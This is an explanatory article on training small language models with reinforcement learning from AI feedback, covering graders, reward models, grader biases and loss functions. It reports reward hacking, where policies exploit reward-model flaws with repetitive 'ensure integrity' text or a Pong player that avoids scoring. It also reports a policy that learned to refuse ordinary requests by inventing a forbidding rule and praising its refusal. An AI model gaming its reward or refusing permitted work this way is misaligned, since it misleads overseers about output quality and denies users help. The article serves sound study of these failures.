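# Training small language models with a reward model built from AI grades: over-optimisation and reward-model quality

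## The method, its parts and its origin

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgements of another. A developer has a large model grade outputs, trains a second model to predict those grades, and then adjusts a third model until its outputs earn high predicted grades. The third model is often small, meaning up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the grader may have 100 billion or more.

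Developers use the method for tasks whose results no program can check, such as summaries, advice and open-ended conversation. When a program can check the answer, as is often the case in mathematics and code, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two approaches as separate parts of "post-training", the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. RLAIF belongs to the part that uses preferences, where the reward signal is less exact and easier to exploit.

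### One prompt through the four parts

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), by Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, includes a prompt in which the user asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community.

The process starts with two or more answers to the prompt, written either by the small model before its training begins or by a pool of other models. One answer might name a clothing firm and describe its donations, while another might discuss corporate giving without naming a company.

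The grader then receives the prompt, the answers and some instructions about what counts as good. It returns a preference between two answers or a score for each. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took preferences, while Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. (Much of the literature says "judge" for grader.)

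The reward model learns from many thousands of these grades. It is usually a language model whose final layer produces a single number instead of the next word, and training raises that number for answers the grader rated highly. Some newer reward models write out a verdict before producing the number. After this training, the developer can stop using the grader.

The last part is the small model, called the policy. It writes new answers to the prompt about companies, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps. The grader doesn't grade these new answers unless somebody sends it a sample.

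### What the training maximises

A policy that chased the score alone could drift a long way from sensible language, so the usual objective charges it for drifting. In words, the policy should maximise its expected reward minus a coefficient times its distance from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the formula as

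$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$. The reward model's score for that answer is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the coefficient $\tau$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

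The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero for an unchanged model and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the trained policy always gives one answer to a prompt, and the starting model gave that answer one time in a thousand, the divergence on that prompt is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

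The objective has an exact solution, which makes it easier to see what the penalty can do:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, so any errors in $r$ are exponentiated too. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer by half a point. At the optimum, that answer's odds against any correctly scored answer are $e^5$, or about 150, times what they should be. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, so this figure is only an illustration. But the penalty only limits the policy's total movement, and it applies equally to deserved and undeserved scores. Some developers drop it. Liu and colleagues, for example, set its coefficient to zero by default because the penalty had not improved their results.

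### Over-optimisation

Developers need two scores to detect over-optimisation. The proxy score, here the reward model's, is the one that training maximises. The reference score, which many papers call the gold score, is one the developer trusts more and uses only for checking. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy score stop bringing increases in the reference score. Typically both scores rise at first, then the reference score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

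Yang and colleagues published an example of over-optimisation. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their reward model had 70 million. The grader, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, also supplied the reference score. They kept training well past the point where the reference score began to fall, then asked the policy for a company that gives back to the community. The answer opens with a passable sentence about judging firms by their donations and sponsorships, but it never names a company. It soon turns into advice that firms "ensure compliance and ensure integrity and integrity to ensure compliance", and it ends in a loop about ensuring quality. The reward model scored this text 7.1, while the grader scored it −0.9.

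A plausible guess is that words like "ensure", "transparency" and "integrity" appeared in the better answers about companies, and the reward model learned to credit the words themselves. Training on preferences fixes only the differences between a model's own scores, so each model's zero is arbitrary and the gap between the two models' scores, 7.1 and −0.9, is not meaningful. The evidence of over-optimisation is that the proxy score rose throughout the run, while the reference score collapsed after a few thousand steps. This is also an extreme case, with a reward model a hundredth the size of its grader and a twentieth the size of the policy.

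Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert, in the chapter *Over Optimization*, points out that an over-optimised policy has improved at the task of scoring well on the reward model. It does so on new prompts too. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against simple reward models eventually reached the maximum score of 9 on held-out prompts, by the measure they had trained on. Testing on held-out prompts therefore reveals over-optimisation only if the answers are scored by a different measure.

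The related term "reward hacking" describes the cause of over-optimisation, the pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls. A policy hacks its reward when it raises the proxy score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of producing better outputs.

### Two errors

Anybody can see that the "ensure" text is bad. Most failures are less obvious, and then it matters where the mistake came in. Write $r$ for the reward model's score, $g$ for the score the grader would have given, and $q$ for the intended quality: what the developer wants, as careful people or a correctness check would measure it. If all three are on one scale, then

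$$r-q \;=\; (r-g)\;+\;(g-q)$$

The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is grader error. When people supply the labels, writers often use a single term for the gap between learned reward and true usefulness, as Liu, Shi and Sun do. An AI grader adds a step between them, and each step can go wrong separately.

Liu, Shi and Sun also explain that a small average error offers little reassurance, because what matters is the error on the outputs that training selects. If a hundred answers are equally good and their scores differ only by error, choosing the highest score means choosing the answer whose error is most in its favour. Training does something similar at every step, and as the policy changes, it also produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

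Graders make a significant number of errors even before any of this selection. The AI labels that Lee and colleagues collected for summaries agreed with human preferences 78% of the time. Human annotators agree with one another on that material about 73 to 77% of the time, so some of the 22% disagreement reflects the difficulty of defining the intended quality.

Many experiments use the grader both to label the training data and to supply the reference score, because this is cheap and needs no human raters. Comparing $r$ with $g$ can reveal reward-model error, but this design does not measure the intended quality $q$. If the policy finds a kind of answer that the grader itself overrates, $r$ and $g$ rise together and neither curve shows a problem.

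This happened to Liu and colleagues. With reward models that output a score directly, the policy's proxy score rose while the grader's score fell, making the reward model's error visible. With reward models that reasoned in writing before scoring, the grader's scores kept rising to the end. Nothing in those scores looked suspicious, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that their 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and append a note praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results highly.

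Removing the reward model does not remove grader error. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models prompted to judge mathematics are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning, even though that setup has no reward model trained to copy the grader.

What a rising reference score shows depends on who produced the reference. If it came from the AI grader whose grades trained the reward model, the result supports a claim about the reward model but doesn't show whether the outputs are good.

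### Where the method came from

The reward model began as a way to reduce the amount of human feedback needed for training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person could reward the system directly, but reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would have been too expensive. Instead, they showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict these choices and used its output as the reward for training the system.

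People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but paid contractors given one or two sentences of instruction supplied many of the labels for the standard tasks.

The same paper describes a policy exploiting the reward model. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then kept the reward model fixed. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. They concluded that labelling should continue during training, so that the reward model is trained on the policy's current behaviour. Many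 later pipelines, including the basic one above, collect labels only once, which is simpler but reintroduces the problem.

Five years later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI labels in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would avoid harm without giving evasive answers, and wrote 16 short principles. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and a new model was then trained on the revisions. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers to provocative prompts. An AI grader read each pair with one randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for answers (A) and (B) became the training label. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues combined these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward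 model on both sets, and ran reinforcement learning against it. They called the procedure "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But Bai and colleagues reported that over-trained models answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, gave a sound answer and then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were.

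The grader may have scored reassurance too highly, or the reward model may have learned a strong preference from a mild one in the grades. Bai and colleagues describe remedies for both. They changed the grader by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and they changed what the reward model learns by replacing all-or-nothing labels with the grader's probabilities. When the grader reasoned step by step, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policies trained on them drifted towards extreme answers. Restricting those probabilities to between 40 and 60% helped. These observations came mostly from reading samples, and the paper has no measurement that would separate the two causes.

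The largest models in that work had 52 billion parameters, and human labels still covered half of the objective. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison, with a setup closer to how people now apply the method to small models. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 supplied all the labels, and both the reward model and the policy started from the smallest. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for an otherwise similar policy trained with human labels. Neither policy did better when the two were compared directly.

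### Why developers train small models this way

The first saving is on labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

The second is scoring during training, where a reward model saves money. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on about 164,000 graded examples. Their longest policy runs lasted 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so each required scores for at least 1.2 million answers, and developers seldom get the settings right on the first run. Sending every answer to the large grader would multiply the grading cost. A reward model lets the developer pay for the grader once, much as it let Christiano and colleagues pay for human judgments once.

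A model with 120 billion parameters may be affordable for grading a fixed set of examples but too slow or expensive to answer every user. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, which means transferring what a large model does into a smaller one. In this case the large model transfers its judgements of other models' writing, and the policy has to learn on its own to produce outputs that satisfy them.

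Using a reward model reduces the computation needed for scoring only if the model itself takes little computation to run. The reasoning reward models in Liu and colleagues' experiments had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they generated written reasoning for every answer. Serving them took four machines with eight graphics processors each, as many as training the policy took.

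## Collecting grades from the larger model

Everything later in the basic pipeline depends on one set of grades, and mistakes in it are hard to see afterwards.

### Preferences, scores and checklists

Besides asking for a preference or a score, a developer can have the grader work through a checklist of criteria.

Preferences are the easiest grades to ask for, but they discard the most information. A grader shown two bad answers still has to pick one, and the label is the same whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. Comparisons determine only differences in quality, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, so no label would change if every answer to a prompt improved by the same amount. Preferences also require more calls to the grader. Four answers make six pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders, as a careful developer does, takes twelve calls, compared with four to score each answer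 separately.

Scores put all the answers on one scale, so the developer can later turn any two of them into a preference, but they miss small differences. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a grader gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, and 14.7% of pairs tied exactly.

A checklist divides the judgement of an answer's quality into smaller questions. It can be used for ranking as well as scoring. The grading prompt in *WildFeedback* (2024), for example, contains five answers and a slot for a checklist, and asks for the answers to be ranked. However, someone has to write the checklist, and the grade won't account for anything it omits.

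In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), changes in style also affected graders' preferences more than their scores. The researchers took answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions answered by six models, and recorded which of two answers each grader favoured. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The rewrite reversed the result about 35% of the time when graders compared the answers directly, and about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. Results were similar across the four graders, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

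Some of those reversals may be correct, since a rewrite can also make an answer clearer. Scores are steadier partly because they are coarser. On pairs built to be equally good, the graders gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, so when the graders picked a winner, the label reflected no real difference in quality. On pairs with a small but real difference, coarse scores would lose information.

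Preferences can also be circular. On answers from a public dataset, Llama 3 70B chose A over B and B over C, but failed to choose A over C, in 7.6% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 10.8%. A reward model that gives each answer a single number cannot reproduce a circular preference, so it must get some of those labels wrong. Scores look like the better default, at least when the criterion is as definite as following instructions.

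### Lee and colleagues' procedure

Lee and colleagues tried to get more out of preferences than a bare choice. Their prompt begins with a preamble that describes the task. A longer version of the preamble also defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters would. A few solved examples may follow. The prompt then gives the source text and two candidate summaries, and ends with the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=", which the grader completes with 1 or 2.

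They recorded the grader's probability for each digit, rather than just the digit it chose, and rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one. Then they swapped the summaries, asked again and averaged the results. For example, if the grader gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and the label for the pair is (0.6, 0.4). This is a soft label, which records that A is probably a little better, where a hard label would record only that A won.

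Swapping the order of the two responses matters because graders favour one position over the other. The largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias, but the labels for these pairs tend towards an even split and teach the reward model little.

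Position bias probably explains much of why small graders do worse. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% with the largest model to 62.7% with the smallest. If the position-driven labels were right half the time, the rest were right about 84% of the time for the largest model and 79% for the smallest. By this rough calculation, position bias accounts for most of the gap.

Better prompts brought smaller gains. Asking the model for a written explanation before reading its probabilities raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding the detailed preamble raised it to 78.0%. Solved examples helped the model judge harmlessness but not summaries, and including eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Even a gain of about two percentage points may matter, since human raters preferred the policy trained on the 78.0% labels to one trained on the 76.1% labels in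 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length.

Grading each pair took two calls to the larger model, each with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation. The estimated cost in 2023 was six cents a pair, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

### Expected scores

Token probabilities improve scores in the same way. Instead of taking the grade that the grader would write, the developer computes an average weighted by probability:

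$$s(x,y)=\sum_k k\,P(k\mid x,y)$$

where $P(k\mid x,y)$ is the grader's probability of giving grade $k$ to answer $y$. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the grades 6, 7 and 8, the expected score is $0.2\times6+0.5\times7+0.3\times8=7.1$. A second answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gets 6.9. The most likely grade is 7 for both, and only the expected scores separate them.

Melikidze and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, on about 61,000 pairs. Expected scores removed the ties completely, but the finer scale may help less than that suggests. With expected scores, the preferred answer in each pair got the higher score 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% with written grades. If both figures are shares of all pairs, as the paper's definition implies, breaking the ties added about one percentage point of agreement and thirteen of disagreement.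 The comparison with human labels was more encouraging. Expected scores agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the single most likely grade.

Letting the grader reason before scoring lowered agreement to 73.5% and cut grading speed to a fifteenth. After reasoning, the model put all its probability on one grade, which turns an expected score back into a whole number. In 88% of pairs, this happened for every aspect of both answers. Bai and colleagues had found the same overconfidence in preferences. Lee and colleagues' results slightly favour reasoning, but they used an older grader and a different task, so a developer has to test whether reasoning helps the grader at hand.

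### Whose outputs to grade

The reward model will have to score the small policy's outputs, so those seem the obvious outputs to grade. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a simple method that takes the prompts from an existing dataset, samples two answers to each from the current policy, and labels the pair.

A small model's answers to the same prompt are often similar, and the larger model is more likely to choose wrongly when it must pick between similar answers. The starting policy's answers also show only the mistakes it makes before training. Outputs from other models cover a wider range of quality, and other developers can reuse the grades. Lee and colleagues labelled summary pairs from an existing OpenAI dataset instead of sampling new ones from their policy.

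The best-known set of this kind is UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 prompts. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. They included several sizes from the same family because a reward model could have learned to credit one family's style if all the good answers had come from that family.

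GPT-4 graded all four answers in one prompt, giving each a separate score from 1 to 5, with a reason, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Showing the answers together was meant to keep the grading consistent, but it can also make an answer's grade depend on the others shown. Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing one of three answers reversed a grader's ordering of the other two in 7 to 17% of cases. In a separate call, GPT-4 critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score.

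Those overall scores turned out to be faulty. Staff at the data-annotation company Argilla sorted the answers by score and found bad ones with the top mark of 10 alongside harshly negative critiques. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. For their own training set, they replaced the overall score with the average of the four aspect scores, which changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 faulty examples are too few to explain this, so most of the change must come from the same grader scoring the same answers differently when asked in a different way, though many of those answers were presumably close in quality.

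A later audit also found many doubtful labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over UltraFeedback and three other public datasets. It scored the preferred answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so its rate of disagreement with the labels is not their error rate.

Melikidze and colleagues built a more recent dataset using a pool of 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Qwen 3 235B scores each answer separately on the same four aspects, using expected scores. A new step chooses which two answers to grade. A small ensemble of reward models predicts a score and an uncertainty for each of the 30 answers, and a selection rule then picks the pair. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the data from each rule and tested it on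 RewardBench 2, which measures reward-model accuracy. The untrained model scored 0.290.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers graded per prompt | Mean grade of better and worse answer | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 and 3.56 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | +0.318 |
| Two answers that both look strong | 2 | 4.86 and 4.58 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 4.71 and 2.11 | +0.339 |
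| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 4.55 and 2.92 | +0.100 |

Comparing two strong answers wastes grades, because the grader can barely distinguish them. Always pairing the same two models is much worse, even though they differ greatly in quality. A plausible reason is that the reward model is trained on only two writing styles and learns to tell them apart. The advantage of the most sophisticated pairing rule is less certain. It averaged +0.282 over five random seeds, about the same as the single run with random pairs, although the repeat runs may have used different settings.

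Random pairs from a varied pool are therefore a reasonable starting point for a reward model. Adding some of the policy's own outputs also seems sensible, because outputs from other models may not include the particular mistakes a small policy makes.

### Measured biases

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure and cancel, by swapping the order of the two answers. Scoring one answer at a time may not avoid it, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also reports position bias in grading against a rubric.

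The closest test of length bias in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment used wordy rewrites, which reversed 35.2% of direct comparisons and 9.3% of comparisons by score. The rewriting instructions asked for dense, technical, expert-sounding prose, so these figures combine the effects of length and apparent authority. Assertive rewrites reversed 35.5% of direct comparisons, and flattering ones reversed 34.9%. These reversals occurred even though the graders were instructed to be as objective as possible and to ignore length.

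Tripathi and colleagues did not test formatting added for show, such as headings and bullet points. Their method would extend to it easily. A researcher would add the formatting to the losing answer, change nothing else, and count how often the preference reverses.

They kept GPT models out of the grading because GPT models had written or rewritten much of the material, and a grader can prefer text from itself or related models. The big datasets lack this precaution. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers and the only one that graded them, and Melikidze and colleagues used a Qwen grader on a pool that included many Qwen models. Neither design can separate the quality of those answers from the grader's familiarity with them. To measure the effect, a developer can have both people and the grader compare answers from the grader's model family with answers from other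 families, and check whether the grader picks its own family more often than people do.

### Why consistent bias is worse than noise

Suppose a grader's preferences flip at random 20% of the time. A pair that should split 80 to 20 in favour of A then splits 68 to 32. The margin shrinks, but most labels still favour A, so with enough labels the reward model still learns the right order. On close pairs, the developer needs roughly three times as many labels for the same precision.

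Now suppose that the grader adds 0.3 points for every extra hundred words. The grade is

$$g = q + 0.3\,w + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the intended quality, $w$ is the length in hundreds of words and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Training on many answers averages out $\varepsilon$, but leaves $0.3\,w$ where it was. More labels only help the reward model to learn the 0.3 more exactly. Reward-model error can fall to zero while grader error stays the same size. Length is also something that a policy can learn to produce, whereas scattered errors give it no general direction to move in.

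Random errors in the grades can do harm, because a reward model trained on a small dataset can memorise individual mistakes. Asking the grader the same question again doesn't always average the errors out, since a grader that always returns its most likely answer will repeat its mistake. Even so, a grader that agrees with people 80% of the time and makes scattered errors may well be a better choice than one that agrees 85% of the time but always errs in favour of long answers.

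### Checking grades against people

The basic way to check the larger model's grades is to have people label a sample of the same outputs without seeing them. Cui and colleagues gave 400 pairs of answers to three students, who could choose either answer or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another only about 56% of the time, so one person's labels are a poor standard for comparison and a majority vote is better.

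Agreement figures from different studies are rarely comparable. Random answers would agree 33% of the time if ties are allowed and 50% if they are not. Lee and colleagues' 78% was measured without ties, and only on summary pairs where the human label was highly confident. The 73 to 77% agreement among people is an estimate for the whole dataset, so comparing the two figures makes the grader look better relative to people than it is.

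The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an agreement rate $p$ with a 95% margin of error of $d$, the number of pairs is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

When agreement is near 70%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 320 pairs, three points about 900, and two points about 2,000. Cui and colleagues' 400 pairs give a margin of about 4.5 points overall, but about nine points for each of the four sources of pairs. Choosing between two prompts whose agreement rates differ by two points requires thousands of pairs, roughly the number Lee and colleagues had.

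An AI grader can agree well with people overall and still be biased. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 and people judge 266 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer from their trained model with one from a rival model. The average win rates for their model were close, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from people, but GPT-4's figure was 15 points higher than people's on one of the three test sets and 11 points lower on another. Each set had fewer than a hundred pairs, so some of these differences are due to chance.

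Testing directly for a suspected bias is better. To check for a length bias, the developer takes pairs in which one answer is clearly longer and compares how often the grader and people choose the longer answer. If the true rates are 65% for the grader and 55% for people, about 370 such pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

This check can't reveal a bias that human raters share with the grader. Lee and colleagues' trained policy wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the starting model's, and correcting statistically for length cut its win rate with human raters from 71% to 59%. A developer who doesn't want longer summaries has to tell both the raters and the grader, or show them answers of equal length.

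## Training the reward model on the grades

After collecting the grades, the developer trains the reward model to predict them for answers the grader has not graded. Better training reduces the reward model's error in predicting the grades, but it does not correct errors in the grades themselves.

### A language model with a one-number output

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Its last layer then converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar reward model, the developer replaces this last layer with a single set of weights, one for each number in the list. The score is the weighted sum

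$$r_\theta(x,y)=w^\top h_\theta(x,y)$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, the first point at which the model has processed the whole text. Training usually adjusts the rest of the model as well as the new weights $w$. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, with no text to generate.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Preferences don't say what number any answer should get, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each answer a positive strength $e^{r}$, and let its chance of winning be its share of the two strengths:

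$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form, and $\sigma$ is the standard symbol for that S-shaped function. Training adjusts the weights to make the grader's choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$ over all the pairs.

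Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the grader prefers A is $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69=0.37$ if the grader chose A and $-\ln 0.31=1.17$ if it chose B.

A soft label weights the losses for the two cases by their probabilities. When the grader puts a probability of 0.8 on A, the loss is $0.8\times0.37+0.2\times1.17=0.53$. More importantly, a soft label gives training a stopping point. The slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the label, so with a hard label of 1 it is $0.69-1=-0.31$. Training would keep widening the gap indefinitely, because the prediction never reaches 1. With the soft label of 0.8, the slope is only −0.11, and it reaches zero when the gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With a label of 0.6, training would narrow the gap to about 0.41. The AI company Cohere used soft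 labels this way for the reward model behind its assistant, according to *Command A* (2025).

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so preferences leave a reward model's zero arbitrary. The zero can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which answer is better. This is harmless in the training objective, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy. But it matters to a developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need a real probability.

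The size of the gap between two answers' rewards can mislead too. Bradley and Terry's rule assumes that choices are noisy and that the better answer wins more often when the difference in quality is larger. But a grader that always returns its most likely verdict will choose a slightly better answer as reliably as a much better one. With hard labels from such a grader, a large gap mostly means that the verdict was easy to predict, though reinforcement learning will still treat it as a large improvement.

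### Regression on numeric grades

If the grader gave scores, the developer can train the reward model on them directly instead of on pairs, minimising $(r_\theta(x,y)-s(x,y))^2$, where $s$ is the grade. The rewards should then differ by 0.2 for two answers graded 7.1 and 6.9, and by 7 for two answers graded 9 and 2. A hard preference label records only which answer is better, so it is the same for both pairs.

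Regression also puts all prompts on one scale, but if the grader gives lower grades to all answers to difficult questions, the reward model has to learn which questions are difficult. That doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. A compromise is to regress on the difference between the grades of two answers to the same question, which removes anything common to both.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these losses. They sampled answers to 10,000 prompts from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B grade random pairs of those answers. The reward model had 3 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Guessing scores about 50%.

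| What the reward model learned to predict | GPT-4o as grader | Qwen3-14B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer won | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Which answer won, with a wider gap required when the grades differ more | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| A soft label computed from the difference in grades | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Each answer's grade | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| The difference between the two grades | 72.7% | 75.7% |

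Knowing how far apart the answers' grades are seems to help a little, and regression seems to use that information best. Which of the two regression losses does better depends on the grader, though, and differences of a point or two may be noise. Lambert notes that developers have not settled on one modification of the basic loss. When Meta trained Llama 2, it required wider gaps between reward scores for clearer preferences, but it dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

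### Getting more than a label from the grader

Zhou and colleagues got larger gains by having the grader improve the training pairs. In their full method, RM-Distiller, the grader first writes its own answer to the prompt. It uses this as a guide to explain what is wrong with the losing answer, then edits the losing answer as lightly as possible until it is just as good. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list, and the losing answer suggests `L[0]`. The grader changes this to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest as it was. The original and edited answers become a new pair, and the reward model can't use length or polish to identify the better one.

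The grader is then reminded of the original answer's score and scores the edited answer. Without that reminder, it often gave the two near-identical texts the same score, and the resulting reward model was less accurate (75.8% versus 78.7%, with Qwen3-14B as grader). Edits that barely raised the score are discarded.

The last component protects the reward model's general language ability, which training on scores alone can erode. The model keeps its original next-token layer beside the new one and is still trained to predict text, using answers the grader wrote.

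With GPT-4o as grader, the edited pairs raised accuracy from 72.7% to 76.8%, and the language practice raised it to 79.5%. The edited pairs also enlarge the training set, so some of their benefit may come from quantity. But the method clearly needs fewer prompts than plain preference labels do. With 1,000 prompts, it reached 76.1%, while plain labels reached 50.3%, no better than guessing. Even with 10,000 prompts, plain labels reached only 70.3%.

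The hard portion of a second benchmark, RM-Bench, separates the two kinds of error unusually well. It pairs a plainly written correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 48.2% of the time, and the reward model trained on GPT-4o's plain labels did so 13.6% of the time. The grader was already weak here, but the reward model was much worse and usually preferred the elaborate answer. RM-Distiller recovered some of the loss, reaching 32.2%.

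The choice of pairs mattered more than the method. Zhou and colleagues also trained on pairs from a curated public dataset, keeping those where GPT-4o agreed with the existing label. The reward model trained on plain preference labels then scored 43.2% on the same hard portion, and the one trained with RM-Distiller scored 42.0%. This result suggests caution about random pairs from a pool of models, at least a pool of four, because the better answer in such pairs may usually be the one with the more elaborate style.

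The improved reward models also trained better policies. Across three reinforcement learning algorithms, RM-Distiller raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on a standard chat benchmark by about two to three percentage points over plain labels. GPT-4o both gave the training grades and judged the benchmark, so the result is evidence only of lower reward-model error. The human evidence is a small test in online customer service, where five experts rated answers from 1 to 5. The starting policy averaged 3.1, the policy trained with plain labels 3.4, and the one trained with RM-Distiller 3.5.

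### Reward models that write a verdict

Some reward models keep the next-token layer and write an assessment before they judge. The developer can then have the model write a score, as Liu and colleagues did, or use the probability of a particular verdict as the reward. *RLBFF* (2025), for instance, takes the reward from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". A hybrid model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) writes criteria and evaluations, then passes the hidden state just before each written score through a layer that outputs a single number.

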